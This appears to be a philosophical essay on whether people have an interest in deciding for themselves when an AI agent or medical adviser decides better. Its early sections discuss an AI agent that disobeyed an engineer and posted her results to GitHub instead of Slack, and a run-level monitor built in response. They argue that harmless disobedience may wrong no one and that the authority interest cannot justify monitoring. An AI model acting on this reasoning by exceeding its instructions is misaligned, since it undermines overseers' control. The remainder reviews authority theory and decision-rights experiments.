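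Ownership is a better model for authority that nobody has promised to obey. In *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, Owens (2026) describes the "prerogatives" that people have over their own bodies and property. A guest must leave when his host tells him to, even though he never promised to. The engineer's instruction can be read the same way. The results and the GitHub account belong to her firm, and "post only to Slack" limits what anyone may do with them. Using the account anyway is then like crossing someone's field without permission and leaving no trace. This too can be a bare wronging, since Taylor observes that they arise in property as well as in promising.

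But ownership explains prohibitions better than it explains instructions to do something. The owner of a van can set the terms on which people drive it, as Owens points out, but owning it doesn't entitle him to make anybody drive. Similarly, the engineer's rights over the account explain why the agent should stay out of it, but not why the agent should finish the report she asked for. Owens also traces property to a different interest, an interest in identifying with things and therefore in controlling them. Someone who defends human control on this basis is no longer relying on the authority interest.

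### A right to command without effective control

Even where the developer has promised, the authority interest takes surprisingly little to satisfy, because it is an interest in a breach counting as a wrong, whether or not the promise is kept. The engineer's authority interest was therefore satisfied even while her results were being posted on GitHub. It would still be satisfied if the agent ignored all her instructions, provided that each refusal wronged her. By contrast, a dishwasher's owner has effective control over the machine, but it owes her nothing.

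People, too, can have a right to decide something without a right to enforce it, or the reverse. In an example Owens takes from Raz, a man's neighbours keep filling his garden with bonfire smoke. He has no authority to order them to stop, but he may be entitled to make them stop by lighting bonfires of his own. Conversely, a parent may be entitled to tell a child to stay at home without being entitled to lock the door.

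OpenAI responded to its incident by working on effective control. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole run, not just single actions. The monitor can stop the run and alert the user, who then decides whether it should continue. OpenAI also made long runs easier for users to inspect. When it replayed some earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A monitor like this could have stopped the post in the engineer's case. But OpenAI justifies the monitor by the risk of unwanted actions, and that justification weakens as the agent's judgment improves. The authority interest can't justify the monitor instead, because that interest is satisfied without one.

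A defender of the analogy could reply that a right which never affects anything isn't worth having. This fits Bennett's reading of Owens, on which having a normative power benefits a person only if it makes some difference to her life. Taylor adds that, for Owens, the power to promise exists only if society recognises it. If agents routinely ignored instructions and nobody objected, people would stop treating instructions as binding, and users would lose the authority that disobedience violates. The authority interest therefore gives developers a reason to build agents that usually obey. But people would still treat instructions as binding if an agent disobeyed one in a thousand, harmlessly and for good reasons, so the interest can't show that the engineer must be able to stop the agent on that one occasion.

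Owens does give effective control a place in his theory, though it comes from ownership. He writes that enforcing people's prerogatives ensures that they have effective control over some private domain. Whether a particular prerogative is worth enforcing depends on how important it is and how burdensome it would be to enforce, so effective control is a matter of degree. It could justify strong safeguards on an agent with access to someone's medical records or bank account, but it justifies very little when an agent harmlessly posts results that the engineer didn't mind sharing.

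### One promise and many instructions

A promise covers a particular act, while people who use AI agents keep giving new instructions as the work goes on. Owens illustrates the difference with a cab driver and a chauffeur. A passenger can agree on every turn with the cab driver before they set off, but after that the driver doesn't have to accept further instructions about how to do his job. The chauffeur may have much more freedom in choosing the route, but he must change it if his employer tells him to. If the engineer writes "Stop, and delete the draft" halfway through a run, she is treating the agent as a chauffeur, and its earlier promise about Slack doesn't cover this new instruction.

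A promise also involves only the two parties to it. The contest's organisers wanted results on GitHub, but they couldn't release the agent from a promise to the engineer. That promise gave her no authority over third parties, so the contestants who copied the method didn't wrong her. One agent can't directly commit another either, so Tang and colleagues count "a colleague will call you back" as an empty commitment if the agent has no means of passing on the request.

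A developer could make the promise cover many acts and many people by assuring every customer that the agent will follow any instructions they give within their own accounts. The limits on which acts a promise covers and whom it is made to would then narrow the analogy without defeating it, although strangers would still owe the customers nothing. But a promise to do whatever someone says is a promise to obey, and Owens thinks this involves a different kind of authority, the kind that employers have.

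### Command and employment

Owens defines a command as an attempt to put someone under a new obligation just by communicating the intention to do so. In *Rules and Rulers* (2024), he asks why people mind being ordered about more than they mind having to follow social rules. He answers that someone who demands obedience also seeks to take over responsibility for it. If an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car and the order turns out to be a mistake, the car's owner should complain to the officer. A promisee doesn't take over responsibility in this way, so people can still blame a man for what he did in keeping a foolish promise. Owens now says that his term "authority interest" used "authority" in an extended sense, which covers control over what others owe but not a demand for obedience.

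He compares three working relationships. A builder agrees to do certain jobs and can refuse instructions that go beyond them. A self-employed lawyer must follow her client's instructions, but only toward an objective they have agreed on, and she uses her own office and staff. An in-house lawyer must take whatever cases her employer assigns and usually relies on the employer's resources. An AI agent that works inside a firm's accounts and accepts new tasks at any hour is most like the in-house lawyer, so command describes the daily use of agents better than promising does.

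It also gives a clear account of who is responsible for what. If the engineer had ordered the GitHub post and it had been a mistake, she would have been responsible for it. Because the agent disobeyed her, the responsibility doesn't pass to her. In Owens's view, an employer shares the blame for what a disobedient employee does only to the extent that the employer could have prevented the disobedience, and the employee remains to blame. Software may be unable to bear its share of the blame, in which case that share falls to the developer or to nobody.

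Yet the employment analogy is weaker support than the promise analogy for the claim that the engineer was wronged. Owens thinks an authority can have the power to issue binding commands without having a right to be obeyed, and he applies this to managers in *Authority and Agreement*. On his view, an employee who simply disobeys breaches an obligation but doesn't wrong the manager *as manager*. In a firm that belongs to its workers, the disobedience wrongs the other workers, if it wrongs anyone. The manager has a complaint of her own only if the disobedience damages her personal interests, and the AI agent's disobedience didn't damage the engineer's.

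To explain why managers have authority, Owens draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because giving orders is often cheaper than negotiating a new contract whenever a machine breaks down or a worker is ill. Owens adds that employees disagree about what is best for the firm, and it couldn't function well if they all followed their own judgment. Neither reason depends on the manager having an interest in deciding. If an AI could settle disagreements equally well and at the same cost, both reasons would support an AI manager as much as a human one. The employment analogy therefore gives the engineer a right to command, but the case for that right is weaker if an AI could decide just as accurately.

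Command is more closely linked to effective control than promising is. Owens holds that someone entitled to command is also entitled, other things being equal, to enforce the command. He suggests that coercion is objectionable partly because it takes away people's responsibility for what they do, and a legitimate command has already done that. This helps explain why an employer may threaten to cut a worker's pay, but it adds little in the case of software. If an AI agent has no responsibility to lose, people need no special entitlement to restrict it, and being allowed to restrict it is not in itself a reason to do so.

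People sometimes want disobedience, too. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) calls for AI teammates that can go beyond strict obedience when necessary, and compares them to guide dogs, which are trained to disobey clearly unsafe commands. Owens's theory can accept this, since he denies that every order binds. An employee doesn't have to obey an order to drive the company van at twice the speed limit. But a guide dog disobeys to prevent an accident, while the agent disobeyed the engineer only because it had a better idea. In a workshop paper on machines that responsibly refuse requests, Kolker, Collins and colleagues (2026) look for justifications for the refusal and ways to override it. If the agent had told the engineer why it favoured GitHub and then waited, it would have improved the decision and left it to her.

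The best evidence in Owens's work for an interest in deciding comes from people who are given orders. Many people want to be their own boss, and he doesn't think this is because contractors have more freedom in practice. His example is a factory farmer whose contract specifies what he must produce, and how and when. A hired farmhand may have more discretion, yet it makes sense for the farmer to prefer his own position, because he agreed to his obligations and nobody can add to them by giving him orders. Owens thinks being ordered about is somewhat shameful, even over something as small as a haircut, because it treats a person as someone whose own view of what he ought to do should not determine what he does. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?* he doubts that an authority's greater wisdom completely removes the shame.

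If he is right, people would lose something by having to take orders from an AI, even if every order were correct. Owens argues that a command takes away a person's right to act on what he knows about his own obligations, so the objection to being commanded doesn't depend on a general demand for equality. This is his reply to a sceptic who puts the farmer's preference down to pride in his status. His theory also makes it doubtful that an AI could give real commands. He conjectures that only someone who takes responsibility for compliance can create an obligation by declaring it, so when warehouse staff get their tasks from scheduling software, any binding orders would have to come from the company. In any case, the interest in not being commanded gives the engineer no complaint about the GitHub post, because the agent acted without her permission but never told her what to do.

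## A patient and an AI adviser that is right more often

The engineer's agent never told her what to do, but an AI medical adviser would. A choir singer, for example, has a small, slow-growing thyroid cancer. Surgeons could remove it, at some risk to the nerves that move her vocal cords. Or her doctors could leave it alone and scan it regularly, and she would live with knowing it was there. She wants the operation. The adviser has asked her at length about her life, and it recommends the scans because it predicts that she would mind a damaged voice far more than the waiting.

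Suppose the adviser has a proven record. Out of 100 patients like her, 90 would get the treatment that best serves their own aims if they followed the adviser, and 70 if they followed their own judgment. The adviser doesn't put the hospital's budget or a doctor's idea of good health ahead of what she cares about. She may still have a reason to make the choice herself. Even if she has none, that doesn't settle whether anyone else may make it for her.

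### Raz's service conception of authority

Owens reports Raz's basic point about authority, which is that it "removes the decision from one person to another". In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asks what could justify this. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are legitimate when they serve the people they direct by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Its core, the normal justification thesis, implies that the singer should accept the adviser's authority if she would act on her own reasons more reliably by treating its directives as binding than by trying to work those reasons out herself.

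Raz arrives at the thesis by thinking about advice. Himma (2007) explains in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* that someone might take a friend's advice just to spare her feelings, but the normal reason for taking advice is that it is probably sound. Raz thinks the normal reason for accepting an authority is similar.

Unlike advice, though, directives have the pre-emptive force that Raz finds in duties. If the adviser had authority over the singer and told her to have the scans, she wouldn't weigh its view against her fear of the cancer. The adviser would already have taken that fear into account, and she could no longer act on it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz compares this to a court's verdict, which settles a matter so that the parties can't keep pursuing it. Raz calls a reason not to act on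 certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. Such a reason leaves the singer free to think about her fear as much as she likes, since he holds that authorities are concerned with how people act, not what they think.

The usual argument for the singer always following the adviser, rather than just taking its view into account, is its track record. Suppose that her mistakes and the adviser's are independent. In 100 such choices, they would both be right 63 times and both wrong 3 times. The adviser alone would be right 27 times, and the singer alone 7 times. If she always followed the adviser, she would get the right treatment 90 times. If she followed her own view in half of their 34 disagreements, picked at random, she would get it only 80 times. Overriding the adviser improves her results only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it.

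Raz also requires authorities to base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct, a condition he calls the dependence thesis. An adviser that always picked the cheapest treatment would fail this condition, even if cheap treatments suited most patients. The singer's adviser meets it because it bases its advice on her own aims. If these were Raz's only conditions, she ought to do what it told her.

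### Matters that are better decided for oneself

Raz adds an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only over matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that the condition is mainly meant to make room for autonomy. Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", because the projects and relationships they take up partly determine what is good for them. If the singer turns down the operation for the sake of her voice, singing may come to matter more in her life than it did before. So she may have reason to decide for herself even if following the adviser would serve her present aims better.

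The answer now depends on whether her treatment is a matter of this kind. Raz gives no general test for telling, though examples help with the extreme cases. Placani imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in such toys loses nothing by leaving the question to the board, so the board easily meets the independence condition. It might not meet the condition for a member for whom the decision was an important exercise of autonomy. Most patients are like the first member when it comes to the brand of surgical thread, but a singer deciding whether to risk her voice is much more like the second.

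The adviser raises the singer's chance of getting the right treatment from 0.7 to 0.9, so under the formula for keeping a decision, she should decide for herself only if deciding is worth more to her than a fifth of the value of that treatment. This assumes that both values can be measured on one scale. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare them, because the value of acting on the right reasons and the value of deciding for oneself may have no common measure. People may also be unable to tell whether an authority brings them closer to what reason requires, since what it requires is often vague.

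Placani presents this as a problem for Raz, who holds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. By that standard, if the singer can't reliably tell whether she should make the choice herself, the adviser has no authority over it and the choice is hers by default.

That default is open to question, because Kirby finds support in Raz's work for two opposite views. On the first, an authority binds people only if they reliably believe it is legitimate, so a singer who distrusted the adviser's record wouldn't have to follow the adviser, even if her distrust was mistaken. On the second, the adviser could have authority over her whatever she believed. Raz says that people who follow an authority are still relying on themselves, because their own judgment leads them to accept it. Kirby argues that Raz can say this only if he takes the first view.

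The independence condition allows the singer to have an authority interest in the wider sense, since her interest in deciding wouldn't depend on anyone having promised her anything. But it doesn't establish that she has one. That would require explaining what she gains from deciding for herself that she wouldn't gain from a better decision made for her.

### Being wiser and having a right to direct

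Even if the patient gains nothing from deciding, Himma denies that the adviser would have authority over her. He starts with a doctor who tells him to eat more fruit and vegetables. The doctor knows more than he does, so he has good reason to give her opinion great weight. If doing so gives him all the benefit of her knowledge, he has no reason to also give up acting on his own assessment.

Himma allows exceptions. It might be sensible for people to let an adviser's directives replace their own judgment if the adviser was infallible and sincere, or if they were hopeless at judging the matter themselves. Second-guessing an expert can be dangerous in less extreme cases too. Himma says that how often people can do it competently is an empirical question, but he points to patients with cancer who check their doctors' advice against the latest research. He thinks this is wise because the doctor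 in charge is often a generalist who can't keep up with the research in one area. That reason is weaker when the adviser is an AI that can read the research faster than any patient. If the singer can't tell which of her disagreements with the adviser are the 7 in which she is right, giving its advice "great weight" will make her right less often than always following it would, unless she ends up following it every time anyway.

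His objection about rights doesn't depend on how well she can second-guess the adviser. Even if it is rational for a patient to do whatever her doctor says, that doesn't give the doctor a right to rule her or the patient a duty to comply. Himma imagines someone who is infallible about morality and always directs people to do what morality requires. People ought to do what this person directs, but only because they already had a duty to do it, not because she directs it. Likewise, if the scans are best for the singer, that is because of her tumour and her voice. The adviser's recommendation is excellent evidence that they are best, but it creates no new obligation for her.

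Raz points out that authorities can give people new reasons by solving coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on. Himma replies that driving on the wrong side is wrong because it endangers people who are following the rule, not because of who made the rule. In any case, the singer's treatment doesn't have to match anyone else's, so the adviser can't gain authority this way.

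Competence also doesn't determine *who* may direct someone. Himma observes that a 16-year-old has many moral obligations, but in many cases only her parents may punish her for breaching them. A neighbour would not gain that right by understanding her obligations better than her parents do. The adviser is in much the same position as the neighbour if the singer chooses badly.

Raz could accept much of this. Placani notes that Raz doesn't regard his conditions as always sufficient, since other moral considerations may matter too. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, goes further and argues that nobody ever needs exclusionary reasons to deliberate well. If Himma is right, the adviser's recommendation could never replace the singer's reasons in the way Raz describes.

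But the singer may gain nothing by deciding, even if nobody has a right to overrule her. Himma's objection would protect a patient who hated making decisions just as well as one who treasured making them. It is a reason against letting a more accurate AI decide for patients without their agreement, whether or not they have an authority interest.

### Weighing AI advice as evidence

Recent work on AI parallels Himma's suggestion that patients should weigh good advice and not simply obey it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks how people should respond to systems that are more reliable than they are. On the view he calls AI Preemptionism, they should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict. He rejects this view because it worsens some familiar problems with trusting experts. A good record can make a system look infallible, so a patient may wrongly assume that its advice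 already accounts for everything she knows. If the system is opaque, it also gives her no reasons to replace the ones she gives up. And unlike a human expert, it may not show the hesitation that would warn her of a mistake.

Lange proposes that people treat the system's output as one reason among others, though usually a very strong one. They should defer by default, but hold back in any of these situations:

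- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human expert or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider. The singer might know, for example, that her choir is about to disband.

All of these are signs that the adviser may be wrong. They would help the singer find the 7 cases in 100 where she is right and the adviser is wrong. If none of them is present, Lange thinks the singer should defer to the adviser.

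Lange counts it as an advantage that his view supports meaningful human control on grounds "independent of any moral or political values". On his view, people have to stay involved so that somebody can notice when the system is mistaken. This is a good argument about present systems, and he thinks few of them would easily qualify for this kind of deference. But because the argument is about accuracy, it gets weaker as systems improve. Suppose the adviser had asked about the choir's future, and a separate program could spot the other warning signs better than the singer could. Lange's argument would then give her no reason to stay involved.

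Lange's argument is also about what people should believe. Kirby stresses that Raz is concerned with practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. The singer could fully believe the adviser that the scans would be best for her and still think that the choice was hers. Lange's argument has no bearing on whether she would be right.

### What choosing could be worth to her

Scanlon's account of why people value choice offers several ways to meet the independence condition. The instrumental value of choice doesn't give the singer a reason to decide for herself, because the adviser serves her aims better than she does. The value Scanlon calls "demonstrative" in his lectures and "representative" in later work looks more promising. A husband gets this value from choosing his wife's anniversary present himself.

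Unlike a present, a treatment for the singer's thyroid has the same effect whoever chooses it. But if she turned down an operation because it might damage her voice, her decision would express how much singing means to her in a way that someone else's wouldn't. So representative value gives her some reason to decide for herself, though much less when the choice is between two almost identical antibiotics. It can also count against deciding. If she would choose surgery in a panic, she might prefer a decision that didn't reflect her state of mind that week.

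The symbolic value of a choice is different, because a patient can enjoy it without making up her own mind. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, presents Tom Walker's case that symbolic value matters in healthcare. It also presents the instrumental account and another on which people make their lives their own by choosing, which is close to what Raz means by autonomy. Suppose the singer intends to follow whatever the adviser recommends. She may still mind if the clinic books the scans without asking her, because asking would have treated her as competent to decide.

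Deciding for oneself is therefore different from having the standing to decide, and Raz's independence condition doesn't clearly separate them. If the singer mainly wants the standing, she can have it without giving up accuracy, because the clinic can ask her and she can accept the adviser's recommendation. The trade-off arises only if she wants to make the decision on her own or rejects the recommendation. A sceptic can also attribute the symbolic value to equality.

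### Whether her word settles the matter

Suppose the clinic does ask, and the singer says she wants the operation. Her surgeon might agree because she thinks refusing would upset the singer so much that the operation is now better for her overall, or because the decision is the singer's to make. The philosopher Daniel Groll distinguishes these reasons in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012). In the first case, the surgeon treats the singer's will as *substantively* decisive, meaning that it is one consideration about her good that happens to outweigh the others. In the second, the surgeon treats it as *structurally* decisive, meaning that it settles what to do and is not weighed against considerations about her good.

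It would be easy to program an adviser to do what the first surgeon does. Let B be the benefit of the operation to the singer and S the benefit of the scans, and let c be a bonus for whichever she asks for. The adviser would then recommend the operation whenever

B + c > S.

However large the bonus, her wish is still only one factor in calculating what is good for her, and a big enough difference between S and B would outweigh it. To treat her will as structurally decisive, the adviser would have to stop comparing S and B once she had made an informed decision.

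Groll concludes that people can fail to respect someone's will even while doing what she wants *because* she wants it. It is appropriate to treat a young child's wishes as one consideration among others, because the child isn't competent to settle the matter. If the surgeon weighs the singer's wishes in the same way, she treats a competent adult like a child, even if she then performs the operation.

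Structural decisiveness reverses Raz's pre-emption. The singer's decision replaces the reasons her surgeon would otherwise act on, rather than the adviser's directive replacing her own reasons. This is what it means for a patient to have decision authority over her treatment. Groll's distinction clarifies what respecting that authority involves, but it doesn't explain why she should have it.

Bodily integrity explains a patient's right to refuse treatment without appealing to any interest in deciding, since nobody may operate on an unwilling adult just because the operation would do her good. But it doesn't explain any complaint the singer has, because she wants an operation, and nobody touches her if the clinic withholds it because the adviser predicts that she will regret it. Equality might explain her complaint if the clinic offers the operation to other people with the same tumour. If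 the clinic follows the adviser's predictions for everyone, the complaint looks more like one about who decides.

The singer could still claim at most a right to choose among the treatments that doctors consider acceptable, because doctors generally don't have to provide whatever a patient asks for. A sceptic might add that we let patients have the final word because doctors have often been too confident that they knew best. If that is the only reason, it is much weaker once an adviser has been shown to know best.

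### An assistant that does what she would have chosen

The adviser tries to find the treatment that best serves the singer's aims. A second, hypothetical assistant predicts what she herself would choose, even if that choice is a mistake, and arranges it without consulting her. She would ask for the operation, so the assistant books it. If its predictions are never wrong, she gets the same treatment whether she decides or not.

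In the early 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen described a kind of freedom that this assistant would preserve, which he called indirect liberty. A person has it when others settle something in her private life as she would have chosen, and do so because she would have chosen it. Sen thought it was a mistake to equate liberty with direct control, since nobody in a complex society can control everything that affects their own life. An unconscious accident victim, for example, can't choose between treatments, but it still matters to her liberty that her doctors pick the one she would have wanted and not the one they prefer.

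The assistant gives the singer full indirect liberty, because her preferences still determine what happens. If she had been less frightened, it would have booked the scans. But the singer is awake and the clinic could ask her, whereas the accident victim's doctors had to guess. She seems to have lost something, even though the assistant did exactly what she would have told it to do.

David Enoch distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which is having the last word about one's own affairs, from autonomy as non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), he argues that what people would have agreed to can matter for non-alienation, but is no substitute for their actual say where sovereignty is at stake. On this view, the assistant takes away the singer's sovereignty even though it never goes against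 her preferences.

It may not do much for non-alienation either. If singing is one of her deepest commitments and she would have chosen surgery only out of fear, the scans fit her values better than the operation does. A clinic that imposed the adviser's recommendation would then bring her life closer to her values while taking the decision away from her. Someone who cared only about non-alienation would have no objection in principle to leaving such decisions to an accurate AI. Anyone who objects even when the adviser is accurate has to appeal to sovereignty, or to one of the values that come from actually choosing.

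Having the last word doesn't guarantee non-alienation, however. Buijsman and colleagues warn that working with an AI system towards a goal can bias how people form their values, leaving them with values that aren't authentically their own. After weeks of discussing tumour growth with the adviser, the singer might care less about the choir and more about her scan results. She would then agree with its recommendations more often, and its record would improve because it had changed her aims, not because it served them better. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that the right kind of friction at the point of choice could help, for example by making users stop and reflect. The adviser could also measure its success against what she cared about before they started talking.

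Removing an unused cancel button would isolate the value of sovereignty. Suppose the assistant books the operation, tells the singer, and lets her cancel. Since the assistant is never wrong about what she would choose, she never presses the button. The manufacturer then removes the button because nobody uses it. Her treatment and its fit with her values stay the same, so if she has lost anything, she has lost the standing to decide. Her position is like that of Owens's reluctant driver, who expects to do whatever his passenger would want but still prefers not to promise, because a promise would give her the decision.

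Real assistants make mistakes, and a cancel button is valuable when they do, which is hard to set aside when judging this case. Raz's point about self-creation doesn't explain the loss either. The assistant can predict which commitments the singer would form by thinking the decision through, but she forms them only if she actually thinks it through, and having a button she never presses doesn't make her do that. The button does have symbolic value, because it shows that the manufacturer recognises her as the person in charge. It would make sense for her to object if the manufacturer removed it for no benefit, but it would be strange to accept a noticeably worse treatment just to keep it. This suggests that the standing to decide has some value of its own, but that most of what patients could lose comes from not doing the deciding. How much people will really give up to keep a decision is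 a question for experiments.

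## Experiments in which people pay to keep a decision

Experimenters can find out what a decision is worth to people by offering them money to give it up. But someone may refuse the money only because she expects the other person to choose badly, dislikes the risk, or minds a stranger earning more than she does. To measure the value of deciding itself, an experimenter has to remove all of these reasons and see whether people still want to be paid to give up the decision.

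*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment on whether people will pay to keep a decision, using a game for two players, called the principal and the agent.

### The price of a decision right

The principal begins with the right to run an imaginary project. Whoever runs it picks one of two versions, one slightly better for the principal and the other for the agent. That player also buys a chance of success, from 0 to 100 per cent, which is called "effort". An effort of e costs 0.01e² points, so a 60 per cent chance of success costs 36. In one round, success under the principal's version pays her 220 points and the agent 190, success under the agent's version pays the reverse, and failure pays each of them 100.

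The principal can hand the project over to the agent, who first secretly fixes the effort he would choose. Without knowing his choice, she states the lowest effort at which she would let him decide. If his effort is at least that high, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. Since her minimum can't change his effort, her best strategy is to state the effort at which she doesn't mind which of them decides, whether she expects him to be lazy or generous. Her opinion of the agent therefore doesn't affect the measurement.

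Suppose a principal would choose an effort of 60 herself. After paying for that effort, she would have a 0.6 chance of 184 points and a 0.4 chance of 64, an average of 136. An agent who chose an effort of 40 and his own version would give her a 0.4 chance of 190 and a 0.6 chance of 100, also an average of 136. If she cared only about average earnings, she would set her minimum at 40, but suppose she sets it at 60. An agent who just met that minimum would bring her 154 points on average, so she seems to be giving up 18 points for the right to decide.

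She might have other reasons for setting a high minimum, such as her attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings. In the second part of the experiment, she therefore values the same two gambles again without any mention of projects or agents. They come up separately, in random order, among the 20 gambles that her own choices over ten rounds have produced. Each lists what she and another participant would earn. For each one she names its certainty equivalent, the fixed sum that she would accept in its place. Let C be the gamble she faces if she keeps control, and D the gamble she faces if the agent just meets her minimum. In the first part she was indifferent between having C along with the decision and having D without it. If the decision is worth A to her, then

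CE(C) + A = CE(D), so A = CE(D) − CE(C).

If she would swap C for 125 points and D for 145, deciding is worth 20 points to her. Her feelings about risk and about other people's earnings affect both valuations, so they can't explain the 20-point difference.

Most participants put a positive value on deciding, and on average they valued D about 17 per cent more highly than C. The stakes were modest, with successful projects paying the principal between 140 and 560 points, and only one randomly chosen round counted for real money. A premium of that size wouldn't justify the choir singer in rejecting her medical adviser's recommendation. Her own judgment has a 0.7 chance of finding the right treatment, and the adviser would raise that by 0.2, whereas 17 per cent of 0.7 is about 0.12. But singing is central to her life, while the projects in the experiment were imaginary, so she could reasonably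 put a much higher value on deciding.

Effort determined the exact odds of success, so the principal couldn't overrate her own skill. But she may have had other reasons to keep the decision right. Whoever held it could also roll the dice that settled whether the project succeeded, so anyone who believed in lucky throws had a reason to keep it. The principal also held the right from the start, and people often demand more to part with something than they would have paid to get it. Keeping the right also gave her power over the agent's earnings as well as her own, which some people may enjoy.

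Fehr, Herz and Wilkening had found a similar pattern in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), where principals often kept authority even when they would have earned more by handing it over. People seem to keep control even without a conflict of interest. Bartling and colleagues cite an experiment by Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens in which principals chose to control agents whose interests matched theirs perfectly.

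*On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, looks for the motives behind the premium. People who valued decision rights more tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, when the decisions were about losses, a stronger wish for others not to interfere. Aversion to paternalism was not a significant factor. This is some evidence against explaining the premium by what Scanlon calls symbolic value, because people who resent paternalism usually resent the suggestion that they are not competent to choose.

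### Betting on oneself

Outside such games, people usually overestimate how good their own decisions are. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, accounted for this by asking participants to estimate how likely they were to answer one quiz question correctly and how likely a partner was to answer another. (This David Owens is an economist, not the philosopher who writes about promises.) Participants then chose which answer to bet on. Maximising their expected earnings, by their own estimates, would have meant betting on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

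Comparing participants' bets with their own estimates already allows for overconfidence, because overconfidence affects those estimates. A participant who wrongly thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of being right isn't paying for control when she bets on herself rather than on a partner she rates at 60 per cent. She pays for control only if she bets on herself despite rating the partner higher. The 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium* also compares participants with people who have accurate beliefs and care only about money. Participants were 20 per cent more likely than such people to choose the bet that depended on their own answer. Overconfidence explained some of this difference, but only a preference for control could explain 34 per cent of it. An experiment that didn't measure people's beliefs could therefore greatly exaggerate how much they value deciding.

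It is less clear that this preference is for *deciding*. All participants freely chose which bet to take, and those who bet on a partner gave up only having their earnings depend on their own knowledge. The preference fits Scanlon's demonstrative value, since winning on one's own answer shows something about oneself. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that a preference for authorship can explain why people keep control in many such experiments. Someone who wants to be the author of a result has a reason to do the task herself, but she can have that reason without anyone else being under an obligation to her.

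### Ceding a decision to an algorithm

The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms that outperform humans. In a follow-up, people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could adjust its predictions at least slightly. How much they could adjust them mattered relatively little. A small adjustment does little to protect anyone against a bad algorithm, so distrust alone doesn't explain this well. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of the singer who never presses the cancel button, but Dietvorst's participants did adjust the predictions and usually made them worse.

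In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf measure this reluctance in money by offering people a menu of choices with different payments for ceding a forecasting task to an algorithm. If someone keeps the task when the payment is generous and cedes it only when the payment is very generous, her choices show roughly how much she must be paid to give it up. They can also show the opposite preference, if she would cede the task even at a loss. The amount reflects everything she dislikes about ceding the task. Ignorance of the algorithm's performance could account for some of it, so the experimenters compare people who have information about that performance with people who don't.

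Comparing AI and human delegates helps separate the wish to decide from distrust of machines. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate to an AI and, separately, to a person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of AI had been the main reason, they should have preferred the person. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that what looks like algorithm aversion may largely be a general preference for making one's own decisions.

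This argument addresses distrust of AI but not overconfidence. A recruiter who thinks she is an exceptional judge of character will delegate too little to everyone, and telling her that the AI usually does better may not convince her that it does better than she does. Her reluctance would look like a preference for autonomy. The quiz experiment could separate the two because participants had stated their beliefs, and the project game could because it involved no skill. Together, the experiments make it likely that some people value deciding for its own sake, but they don't show how much of the reluctance to use AI comes from this.

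People's own explanations are mixed too. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants negotiated with several other people and could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated for them. Overall, they preferred the adviser, although they earned more with the delegate. Those who preferred the adviser mostly said they wanted to stay in control ("I still have full control"), and those who preferred the delegate liked having less to think about. Some who rejected AI altogether wrote things like "I don't trust AI bots". The researchers didn't formally measure psychological needs, and people may want full control in case the AI makes a bad offer.

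The survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes a further possibility, called the experiential value of human involvement. People may enjoy taking part in an activity, whatever comes of it. Someone who likes planning holidays would lose that enjoyment if an AI planned a perfect one, even if she could veto every hotel. Someone who hates planning but insists on the veto gets no such enjoyment. Only the second person clearly cares about having the final say.

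### Choosing among equally accurate AIs

An equal-accuracy comparison removes the worry about bad offers by stipulation. *Position*, a paper by Keswani and colleagues for a machine-learning conference in 2026, includes a survey of 150 people in the United States. It described three kinds of AI:

- A process-hidden AI can't accurately explain how it reached its decision.
- A machine-reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning may feel foreign to people.
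- A human-reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and its reasoning mirrors that of a thoughtful, informed person.

When respondents supposed that all three were equally accurate, 86.6 per cent could imagine preferring the human-reasoning AI in some situations. The researchers then asked about 16 specific uses. A statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on a moral dilemma and decisions about scarce medical resources. Respondents leaned towards the machine-reasoning AI for troubleshooting software and flagging credit-card fraud. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, many had no preference. People seem to care how an AI reasons mainly when a decision involves moral judgment.

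The survey also asked respondents to rank AIs for decisions about kidney transplants and unavoidable car accidents. This time every AI matched the respondent's own considered decisions equally often, but respondents could modify only some of the AIs. Their first choice was a human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and that they could modify. The same AI came second when they couldn't modify it, and a machine-reasoning AI that they could modify came third. Respondents wanted to be able to modify the AI's reasoning, but they cared more that it reasoned as they would.

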